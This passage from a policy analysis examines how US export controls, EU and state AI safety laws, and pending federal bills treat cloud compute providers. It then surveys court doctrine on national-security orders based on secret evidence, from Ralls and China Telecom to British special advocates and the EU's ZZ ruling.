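Nobody knows how many licenses the rule will require. BIS must now handle applications for data centers with Chinese customers and for every shipment to a non-American buyer in five large markets. An application for 50 chips for a university in São Paulo joins the same queue as one for 50,000 chips for a cloud company in Johor.

In 2024 the bureau had fewer than 600 employees for all its work, from machine tools to satellite parts, and only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. It carries out roughly 1,000 end-use checks a year, in which officials visit foreign recipients to see whether the goods are where they should be. These visits work fairly well for detecting smuggling, since an officer can count the servers in a hall. They work much less well when chips are rented out, because the officer would find every chip in place and would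 then need to go through contracts, payment records and log-ins to learn who had used them.

BIS could reduce the burden by approving trusted data centers in advance, but it abolished the validated end-user program for data centers along with the AI Diffusion Rule. It could also decide small, simple applications quickly and publish the conditions it usually imposes. Applicants can currently infer almost nothing about their chances from the policy of "case by case" review.

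### Politics and the sale of chips to China

Export controls are an instrument of foreign policy, and a president can change them overnight. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules. WilmerHale interprets the statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

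The US government has changed its policy on selling chips to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier controls. That summer it agreed to grant licenses, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for a 25 percent share. A company planning a data center over five years can't learn much from these decisions about what officials will consider dangerous next year.

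The policy became a formal rule in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Sales to China also must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers.

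Those limits protect American buyers but allow very large sales. If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s to customers in the United States, up to 100,000 could go to China. On the assumptions used earlier, a developer with all 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The chips' combined speed would be about 130 times the level at which a foreign data center needs a license to serve a Chinese company.

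The January rule also requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers so that prohibited parties, such as a university that works for the Chinese military, do not get remote access to the chips. American officials would have great difficulty checking whether the buyer had done so, and could not switch off the chips if it hadn't.

Approval to sell chips does not guarantee sales. Nvidia told investors that it had sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the three months to October 2025, months after the US government agreed to license them, while Chinese officials discouraged domestic firms from buying. The public has no complete list of what BIS has approved since, because the law generally requires the bureau to keep license applications confidential. Outsiders mostly have to rely on company accounts and officials' remarks, so it is difficult to judge whether BIS treats similar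 applicants alike under its case-by-case policy.

### Renting compared with selling

The January and November rules fit together poorly. BIS will consider licensing the sale of H200s to a company in Shanghai, which could then use them without supervision for as long as they worked. Yet the same company needs a license, reviewed on the same case-by-case basis, to rent far fewer of them from a data center in Ireland.

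Egan and Heim argue for renting out chips rather than selling them, partly because rentals can be controlled more precisely. A provider can limit a customer to a certain number of chips, for a certain period and for a declared purpose, while a buyer can use the chips for their whole working life. If that is five years, buying 758 H100s provides about 20 times as much computing as renting them for 90 days. Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization that has published much of the work on compute providers.

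Until November, though, a data center in Malaysia had little reason to use this control or even look into its Chinese customers. A provider also can't take back a finished model. If officials discover after 90 days that a rental served the Chinese military, they can prevent the next training run, but the customer will already have copied the weights.

Licenses under the new rule could put the GovAI argument into practice. BIS might let the Irish data center rent 2,000 H200s to a Chinese car maker for six months, on condition that the data center keeps usage records, reports any change of purpose and closes the account on request. That would give the United States more information and control than selling the same chips to the car maker. Case-by-case review also allows officials to refuse such applications while approving sales, which would encourage the purchases that Egan and Heim warned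 about.

### What Congress and BIS might do next

Two other bills deal mainly with chips as goods. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, so that Nvidia could tell if a server sold to Malaysia turned up in China. This would help against smuggling but would not detect a rental, because the rented chips would still be in Malaysia.

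The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with large arms sales. This would check presidents who relax controls in return for money or trade concessions. It would also make each large sale a political contest and could slow decisions that depend on technical details. Sponsors of export bills often try to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, usually in December. The Remote Access Security Act would do more than either bill to control cloud services, because it addresses the weakest point in BIS's legal position.

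BIS could also widen its own rules. A Commerce Department draft that became public in March 2026 would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Officials could then have made customer checks a license condition for data centers in Japan or Germany from the start. The draft would also have meant many more applications and renewed quarrels with allies, who had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule for similar reasons. The November rule is narrower. It lets most countries import chips without a license and relies on sellers and data centers to notice when a Chinese company is using them.

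## Compute checks within an AI safety law

The Swiss developer that can rent 30,000 H100s in Ireland without a US export license still has to follow the European Union's AI Act if it sells its model in the EU. Over 90 days those chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the run would pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ on the tenth day. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A company that has booked 30,000 chips for three months knows before it starts that it will pass the threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Irish data center has no duties under these rules.

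### Safety laws in Europe and three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that also regulate the developers of the largest models. The table gives their main terms. The AI Act calls the developer of a model its "provider", which does not mean the company that supplies the chips.

| Law | In force | Developers covered | Main duties | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
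| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Those selling in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document, test and secure the model, and reduce its risks | Without undue delay | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
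| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Mainly large developers, as in California | Publish a safety framework and register with the state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

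Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York do not require the annual outside audit. The information on the Illinois penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

None of the four laws appears to require a compute provider to check its customers or keep usage records. They affect providers only through contracts. Under the AI Act, for example, the developer of a model with systemic risk must protect the physical infrastructure as well as the model, so a developer that rents its chips must get the data center to promise adequate security. If the data center breaks that promise, the developer can sue, but these rules give the Commission power over the developer, not the data center. The developer must also document how many operations the training took, and officials have no other routine source for that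 number.

### California's SB 1047

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have regulated compute providers directly, passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section set duties for anyone who operated a "computing cluster". The bill defined a cluster as a set of machines that could train AI, had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and shared a data center network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The network condition excluded servers that could not work together on one large model.

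The operator's duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". For a new model, this meant more than 10²⁶ operations costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. On H100s, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell below $1.42 an hour, the bill would no longer cover the same run. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could already perform that many operations for about $70 million, which is below the threshold.

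The definition of a cluster left out many sites that could train a covered model. It used the same speed threshold as President Biden's 2023 order, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs 32,500 H100s, which together reach only a third of that speed, or two-thirds in 8-bit arithmetic. The operator of a site that size would have had no duties unless "theoretical maximum" included the faster mode that skips zeros. The threshold should have been no more than a third as high.

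SB 1047 required operators above the threshold to have written procedures for collecting a customer's identity, business purpose, email address and telephone number. They also had to record how the customer paid, including the account number or cryptocurrency wallet. The wording closely follows the Commerce Department's cloud proposal of January 2024, but SB 1047 also covered American customers. It did not require operators to identify the customer's owners, so the Singapore start-up described earlier could have truthfully given its own name, bank and telephone number.

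The operator then had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. If a customer repeatedly used that much computing power, the operator had to validate the original information and repeat the assessment each time. The bill did not clearly require validation before the first run, so a front company that needed to train only one model might have avoided validation.

Operators also had to keep the IP address, date and time of each log-in or administrative action. They had to keep records of their compliance for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. They did not have to report large runs as they happened, so the attorney general would have needed some other reason to request the records. An operator could limit the personal data it collected by requiring a corporate customer to give company contact details rather than an employee's.

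Finally, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any computing resources that the customer was using to train or run models. The bill did not specify when the operator should use this ability, though the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Developers needed a similar ability and had to consider whether using it would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not require operators to consider this, although a cloud company that closed a developer's account might also switch off a finished model that hospitals were using.

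The penalties for operators were very small, with a maximum of $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. A provider that earned $140 million from a 90-day run would take in about $65,000 an hour, more than the maximum fine for a first violation. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have owed 10 percent of the cost of its computing power, or $14 million for the same run, and 30 percent for a later violation.

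### Why SB 53 has no provider duties

Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them. He did not single out the duties on computing clusters. The legislature's papers also suggest that these duties were not the main point of dispute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed an earlier version with the same definition of a cluster. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later described the customer checks and shutdown duty while proposing changes to other parts of the bill.

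Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster, rather than as a shorter copy of SB 1047. He added the duties on developers that summer, after an expert group convened by Newsom had recommended more transparency. Wiener does not seem to have explained publicly why he left out the provider duties. Most likely, he rebuilt the law from the parts with the most support, and few people were asking for the provider duties.

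Wiener won a seat in the US House of Representatives in November 2026. His federal agenda, as summarized in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), includes safety standards, independent verification, fines and whistleblower protections. The summary does not mention checks by cloud companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), they published a 269-page draft on June 4, 2026, then split it into 11 bills so that each could go to a suitable committee. One of these, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains the safety rules for large models.

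It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor to check that they follow it, and file a statement naming their main owners. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

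This organization has a harder job than an ordinary auditor because it must judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows them. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization reports at least every six months and can see unredacted records. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this arrangement because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law.

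The developer would still choose the organization that assesses it, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The bill adds conflict-of-interest rules and lets the department revoke an organization's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. These measures are useful, but assigning the organizations at random and paying them from a central fund would be better. The organizations would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

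Trahan's summary lists no duties for compute providers, but an emergency order could still involve them. The Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knew of it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. If the Secretary suspended a run at Abilene and notified Oracle of the order, Oracle would probably have to stop supplying the chips or risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day. A court might have to decide whether merely carrying out an existing rental contract counts as acting in concert.

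The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule covers any action with that purpose or effect, so an official who wanted to stop a dangerous run by telling a cloud company to close the developer's account would have to use an emergency order. Export controls would still be available if the objection was to the customer's nationality. LawAI, a legal research organization, supports legislation partly because existing powers were not designed for frontier AI and offer the affected company no due process. Under the bill, the developer could get a hearing within 30 days of applying for one, and the Secretary would have to justify the order.

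One clause on thresholds seems badly chosen. The department could raise the figure of 10²⁶ operations but could not lower it as algorithms improve.

### The November rewrite and competing bills

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass in its July form. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would require reports on more kinds of incident. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so Trahan will have more influence in January. The unfinished bills lapse then, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. President Trump could still veto any bill that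 passes.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill relies on government testing instead of private assessors. According to Biometric Update, developers above the threshold would have to submit their models to an Energy Department program before release. The department could demand the code, training data and weights, and a developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The program would give officials much more technical information than any cloud company has, but only about the models that developers submitted.

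In November Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill that would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts the bill's mandatory reviews with the administration's voluntary testing framework.

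Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a much more drastic framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and inspectors could directly trigger an emergency shutdown.

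Every other design lets one company own both data centers and an AI laboratory, which gives it a reason to help the laboratory hide a run. Splitting ownership would weaken that reason. Google would probably have to give up either its models or its data centers, and its AI laboratory would become an ordinary customer of another company. The plan would also prohibit companies from holding stakes in each other, because such stakes could recreate the shared interest. But Google designs its chips and models together, and separating them could take years and make both more expensive. That is a drastic step if the aim is only to get honest usage records, which an inspector could check against electricity bills. Jayapal has other aims too, including more competition. Her framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether Oracle or Crusoe would need a charter.

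### The developer controls the risk

Supporters of a safety law argue that duties should fall on the company that can reduce the danger. The developer chooses the training data, tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether to release it. Oracle can stop a training run at Abilene, but it can do none of these things and so cannot make the model safer.

This is a good reason to give the developer most of the duties. It doesn't justify leaving out the provider, because the developer also decides what to tell the regulator. A trading firm could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for its own use and report nothing. The model would never appear on the market, so no outsider would test it. An employee might speak up, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers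 no channel for reporting violations. The cloud company would still have evidence of the training run, because it would have charged the firm about $280 million.

Critics of integration can fairly object that legislators treat compute providers as an afterthought. Current laws barely mention them. SB 1047 gave them one section, with a definition that missed many relevant sites and a negligible fine. A legislator who has spent a year negotiating over model tests has little attention left for network speeds and reseller contracts, and an agency set up to evaluate models may not hire people who know how to inspect a cluster.

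The FRONTIER Act could be fixed quite easily. It already forbids large developers from training a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and the department would publish a list of those that had filed one. Congress could prohibit providers from starting a very large run for a customer that was not on the list. Some customers would have legitimate reasons for not being listed, such as a start-up that had raised $2 billion but had no revenue yet. They could instead sign a declaration describing the planned run, which the provider could send to the department.

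### Provider records and model tests

A single regulator could compare what a developer reports with what its cloud provider measured. Suppose a developer declares one model, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but the provider recorded 6 × 10²⁶ in the same year. Experiments could account for some of the difference, but the total is five times the declared run, above Egan and Heim's estimate of two to four times. An official could ask whether the developer had trained a second model. If tests also showed that the declared model was much better at finding software flaws than others of its size, the official could ask how much additional training it had received.

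This comparison would be harder with separate authorities, because a body that certified providers would hold the usage records, while the Energy Department or a private assessor would hold the test results. They could exchange files, but each would need legal authority to share trade secrets and a reason to think the other's file was relevant. Under the FRONTIER Act, even the licensed assessors might struggle to get the provider's figures, because the developer must give them its own records but may have no right to Oracle's records.

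A safety regulator would know much less about foreign customers than BIS does. BIS has license applications, shipping records and contacts in the intelligence agencies. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which will receive that state's incident reports, has none of these. A front company registered in Delaware would look like any other American business to a state official, and a company would not have to declare a run as small as the Singapore start-up's.

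The FRONTIER Act puts the regulator in the Commerce Department, which would help because BIS is in the same department. The list of customers that declare very large runs would be only a page or two long, so BIS could easily compare it with its own files. NSA testing could not replace this check because reviewers would learn what a model could do, but not who really owned the company that trained it. Private assessors are even less suited to the task because, as Gottheimer points out, outside testers lack the necessary clearances.

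### Conflicts between states

Obernolte and Trahan called for a single national law in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the risks cross state lines. So far, the state laws conflict less than their argument suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially harmonized and says they have created a national standard in practice. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's ordinary 15-day deadline, and an audit done for Illinois breaks no New York rule.

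State laws could conflict more seriously over the duties they place on cloud providers. A provider can send the same report to three states, but it cannot stop a training run for one state and continue it for another. If a California court ordered the shutdown of a cluster in Texas, Texas officials might object, and the company could argue that California had no authority over a building in Texas. California has a stronger claim to regulate models sold to Californians than computers in another state.

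The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not solve this. It blocks states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Under that wording, California and every other state could probably still require cloud companies to check their customers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft's limits on state laws would have expired after three years. The limits in the July bill have no expiry date. Congress could therefore settle the rules for developers indefinitely while leaving providers with up to 50 sets of rules. If Congress added a federal duty on providers, it would have a better basis for overriding state laws on the same subject.

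### Training abroad

A safety law can treat domestic and foreign training the same way because its threshold depends on the model, whereas the BIS rule depends on the customer's nationality. This is fairer, and it would cover dangerous domestic training runs, which export controls do not.

A developer might respond by training in another country, but it would usually still have its own duties. The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them, and the FRONTIER Act covers developers that operate in interstate or foreign commerce. If OpenAI trained its next model in Norway, it would still need a safety framework and a licensed assessor. It would also have to find tens of thousands of spare, linked chips there, so moving a run just to avoid paperwork would rarely be worthwhile.

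The provider's duties are easier to escape, because a data center with no business in the United States could ignore them, just as it could ignore an American certificate. Congress could address this by requiring developers to produce signed usage records from every provider they had used, foreign or domestic, before selling a large model in the United States. A provider might refuse to supply records or falsify them, but a developer planning a training run costing over $100 million could choose a provider that agreed to be inspected.

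This works only for developers that want American customers. A developer that trained a model in Malaysia and used it only for its own operations there would have no reason to produce the records. The AI Act has a similar weakness, because its duties mainly depend on putting a model on the European market. If the Swiss developer used its model only internally, it might avoid most of these duties, and the Irish data center would have no duty to tell anyone about the run.

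## What the law requires when the evidence is secret

Under any of the three designs, officials may want to stop a rental for reasons they are unwilling to give. Suppose the Commerce Department orders the Ohio cloud company with 20,000 H100s to close its largest account because an intercepted message suggests that the customer works for the Chinese military. The order rests on a confidential finding, meaning a government conclusion about a provider, customer or model, where officials withhold the evidence or reasons for that conclusion. What the company can learn and contest depends on which law the department used and exactly what it keeps secret.

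### Four things a government can withhold

| Withheld | Example | What the company can still contest |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | The department says that the customer works for the Chinese military, but does not mention the intercepted message | The charge itself, using ownership records, contracts and witnesses, and the department's legal power |
| The reasons | The department orders the company to close the account "for national security" and adds nothing | Legal power and procedure, but it can only guess at the facts |
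| The criteria | The department says that the customer scored too high in a risk assessment, but not what the assessment measures | The accuracy of any facts it learns, but not whether they should count |
| The decision | The department quietly tells chip makers not to supply the company | Nothing, until it finds out why its orders have stopped arriving |

A company that knows the charge can often answer it without seeing the evidence. The Ohio company's customer could produce records of its investors, contracts and staff whether the government's source was an intercept or an informer. If it didn't know the charge, it would have to guess which fact about itself the government objected to.

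Secret criteria also affect companies the government has not acted against, because those companies can't tell what to avoid. An undisclosed framework for testing AI models would put developers in the same position.

American judges distinguished giving reasons from disclosing evidence in the D.C. Circuit's *Deak v. Pace* (1950). A statute entitled Army employees dismissed on security grounds to a statement of reasons as full as security allowed, and the judges ruled that the statement had to be precise enough for the employees to answer. Because that right came from the statute, a law on compute providers would need similar wording to give companies the same protection.

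### Ralls and the unclassified evidence

The US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking anyone's property without due process of law. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the leading case on what this means for a business facing a national security order. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four small companies developing windfarms in Oregon, near a Navy installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, restricted Ralls' access to the sites. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had met officials, answered their questions and submitted written arguments, but it never learned which facts worried them.

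The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the order violated the Constitution. Before the order took effect, the government should have told Ralls about the planned action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Officials did not have to disclose classified evidence or the president's thinking. The judges didn't decide whether the windfarms were dangerous. They sent the case back to a lower court, which could still consider whether executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice confidential, covered part of the unclassified material. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

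The ruling would help the Ohio company if the department had relied partly on corporate registries or news reports. But if the department's whole case was the intercepted message, a right to the unclassified evidence would get the company nothing.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. US Department of the Treasury* (2012). The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity and told it only one of its three reasons. The court held that this violated due process and that the Treasury should have offered some substitute for the classified evidence, such as an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity still lost most of its case, because the judges thought a fairer procedure would not have changed the outcome.

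Ralls also matters for orders that end before the courts can finish reviewing them. CFIUS's restrictions lasted 57 days before the president's order replaced them, and the government argued that the courts could no longer review them. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because no company could take a case through every court in 57 days. A developer subject to a 45-day emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could make the same argument if it had reason to expect another one.

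### China Telecom and the separate licensing body

The closest precedent for withdrawing a provider's certificate is the D.C. Circuit's *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorizes companies to carry telephone and internet traffic into and out of the United States. China Telecom, which belongs to the Chinese state, had held an authorization since 2001. In April 2020 the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies recommended revoking it, but the decision was the FCC's.

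The FCC asked China Telecom to respond, and the company filed a 72-page brief with 15 exhibits. The FCC opened revocation proceedings that December, took public comments and received another 62 pages from the company. In November 2021 it revoked the authorizations, 19 months after the agencies' recommendation. The FCC also had classified surveillance evidence but wrote in its order that it did not need this evidence to reach its conclusions.

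The judges upheld the order on the unclassified record alone. China Telecom did not dispute that the Chinese government owned it, or that it could copy and misdirect American traffic. It had also broken promises it made in 2007 by letting foreign affiliates access American records and by not telling security agencies about two applications. The judges ruled that the FCC did not have to wait until the company had spied on anyone.

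China Telecom asked for access to evidence, a live hearing before a neutral judge and a chance to correct its faults. To decide whether the Constitution required more procedure, the judges weighed the company's interest, the likelihood that it would prevent a mistake, and the government's need for speed and secrecy. They refused every request, mainly because the company didn't contest the important facts and couldn't explain what it would have done at a hearing.

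They did read the classified record privately to check whether anything in it would have helped the company, and found nothing. This check is useful, but judges may not recognize a helpful fact without knowing what the company knows. Suppose a secret report on the Ohio company's customer gives its parent's address as an office in Shenzhen. A judge would see nothing favorable, but the customer might know that a different company with a similar name had rented the office.

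In the companion case, the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (2022), China Telecom claimed a constitutional right to see the surveillance evidence. The judges dismissed the dispute because the FCC's order stood without that evidence, so the claim remains undecided. The D.C. Circuit first issued its opinion in the main case under seal and made it public the following month.

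A body that certified compute providers could adopt the FCC's arrangement. Intelligence agencies would send it a recommendation, with a version the provider could read, and the body would have to defend its decision on a record the provider could respond to. This would usefully push officials to find public evidence. It is less clear that the body would ever overrule the agencies, because it would know less than they did and judges would defer to both.

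China Telecom was also an easy case, because nobody had to reveal a source to show who owned it. But when a Chinese company uses a start-up in Singapore to hide its involvement, the only proof of the connection may be classified.

### TikTok's classified filings

In 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell its American business or see it shut out of the United States. The government defended the law in court partly with classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) and said in a footnote that its ruling rests on the public record, "without reference to the classified evidence".

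The Court declined to consider the secret material, but it did not forbid secret evidence. Only Justice Neil Gorsuch discussed the question, in a separate opinion. He welcomed the Court's decision and wrote that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns". He also suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts court rules might find a way to handle such evidence while still letting the other side respond.

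The case is a limited guide to what a compute provider could expect. It concerned freedom of speech and a law that named TikTok, whereas a provider would usually be challenging an agency's decision about its own business. The judges also accepted the government's prediction that China might demand users' data, whether or not it had done so. Because they deferred so much, the government could win with a modest public record. Neither this ruling nor the one in China Telecom's case shows what a court should do if the government has no public record at all.

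### The supply-chain law

Congress wrote a more detailed procedure in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the heads of homeland security, defense and national intelligence, advised by a council of agencies, bar a company's products from federal purchases or remove them from federal systems. A cloud company could lose its government customers under this law, but it could still rent chips to private ones.

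The council must tell a company that it has recommended such an order and which criteria it used, even when the evidence is secret. It must also share the information behind the recommendation as far as national security and law enforcement permit. The company then has 30 days to respond. Under a related power, an agency can exclude a company from particular contracts, and in urgent cases it can do so before giving notice.

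Under the U.S. Code, the company can challenge these orders only by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of being notified. The government must file the record that the deciding official relied on. The company receives the unclassified parts, subject to protections for privileged material and trade secrets, and the judges read the classified parts without the company's involvement. They can cancel an order that is arbitrary or unconstitutional, goes beyond the statute, lacks substantial support in the record or violates the required procedure.

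This procedure would be a better starting point for a certificate than constitutional law alone, because everyone would know in advance who gets which documents. Its main weakness is that nobody argues the company's side on the secret evidence. The 60 days to petition also start only when the company is notified, so the right is of no use to a company that never learns of the decision.

### Export decisions

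Companies have far fewer rights under the Export Control Reform Act, because it exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. According to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), the exemption covers the APA's main rules on agency procedure and court review. The two exceptions concern penalties for violating export controls and penalties for violating the rules against foreign boycotts.

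A server maker that BIS accuses of shipping chips illegally can therefore demand a hearing before the department fines it, but a company can't demand one when it is refused a license. The previous export law had a similar division. The National Academies observed that companies could get enforcement actions reviewed far more easily than other decisions under that law, and ACUS, a federal body that studies government procedure, described its licensing decisions as final and unreviewable.

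BIS's own regulations require it to warn an applicant before refusing a license and to explain why, as specifically as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can later appeal within the Commerce Department. But BIS can suspend or revoke a license without notice, and it can impose a new license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter.

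A court can still hear a claim that BIS violated the Constitution or had no power to act. The second kind of claim is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List. The D.C. Circuit confirmed that the export law ruled out ordinary review, so it considered only whether the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded its powers. It thought the company was unlikely to show this.

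A due-process claim like Ralls' might have a better chance, but mainly for American companies. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1999 that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. A Malaysian data center could therefore lose its chip supply because of a confidential finding and have no constitutional claim, while an American cloud company with a site nearby could bring one.

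### Special advocates in Britain

British law more openly allows judges to rely on secret evidence, but it gives the excluded party a special advocate who can challenge that evidence. Parliament introduced special advocates for immigration cases in 1997 and allowed closed proceedings in ordinary civil cases in the Justice and Security Act 2013. A judge must first agree that open disclosure would damage national security and that closed proceedings would serve the fair administration of justice.

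A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who reads the secret material and represents the excluded party's interests in the closed hearing. The advocate can press for more disclosure, point out contradictions and question the government's witnesses. But after reading the material, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the excluded party, and the government can object. An advocate for the Ohio company's customer might read about the office in Shenzhen but be unable to ask the customer whether it had ever worked there. In 2011 most special advocates told the British government that closed proceedings were inherently unfair.

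In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the government had to tell a terrorism suspect, known as AF, enough of the allegations for him to give his special advocate effective instructions. AF was under restrictions similar to house arrest, which the government then revoked rather than disclose more. In 2011 the new UK Supreme Court declined to extend this minimum disclosure to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. A company that loses a cloud contract might not be entitled to it either.

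*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) is the more encouraging British case for a business. The Treasury had ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with an Iranian bank. The Supreme Court canceled the order, in part because the Treasury had never given the bank notice or a chance to respond. The court also held a closed session to read a secret judgment from a lower court, and found nothing in it that affected its reasoning.

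### ZZ and the essence of the grounds

The EU Court of Justice set a clearer minimum in *ZZ* (2013). ZZ was a French and Algerian citizen who had lived in Britain for years. In 2006 the British government refused to let him return, and a tribunal upheld the decision in a short public judgment and a secret one. British judges asked the EU court how much he was entitled to know.

The court ruled that a national court must see all the evidence and decide for itself whether security reasons prevent disclosure. The government must prove that they do. If it fails and still refuses to disclose the material, the national court must decide the case on what the person concerned has seen. If disclosure would endanger security, the government may withhold the evidence, but it must still tell the person the essence of the grounds for its decision.

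*ZZ* concerned an individual's right to move within the EU. A month later the court took a similar approach in *Kadi*, a case about frozen assets. A European cloud company could therefore reasonably rely on both in a dispute under EU law, though neither decision binds American judges.

For the Ohio company, the essence might be a sentence such as "Your customer takes instructions from a research institute of the Chinese military." That would reveal the reasons but not the intercept. Under Ralls, the company is entitled to the unclassified evidence, which could be much more detailed than that sentence or could be nothing at all. The European rule gives better protection in the hardest cases because it does not depend on whether officials have an unclassified source.

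### Protecting sources and correcting mistakes

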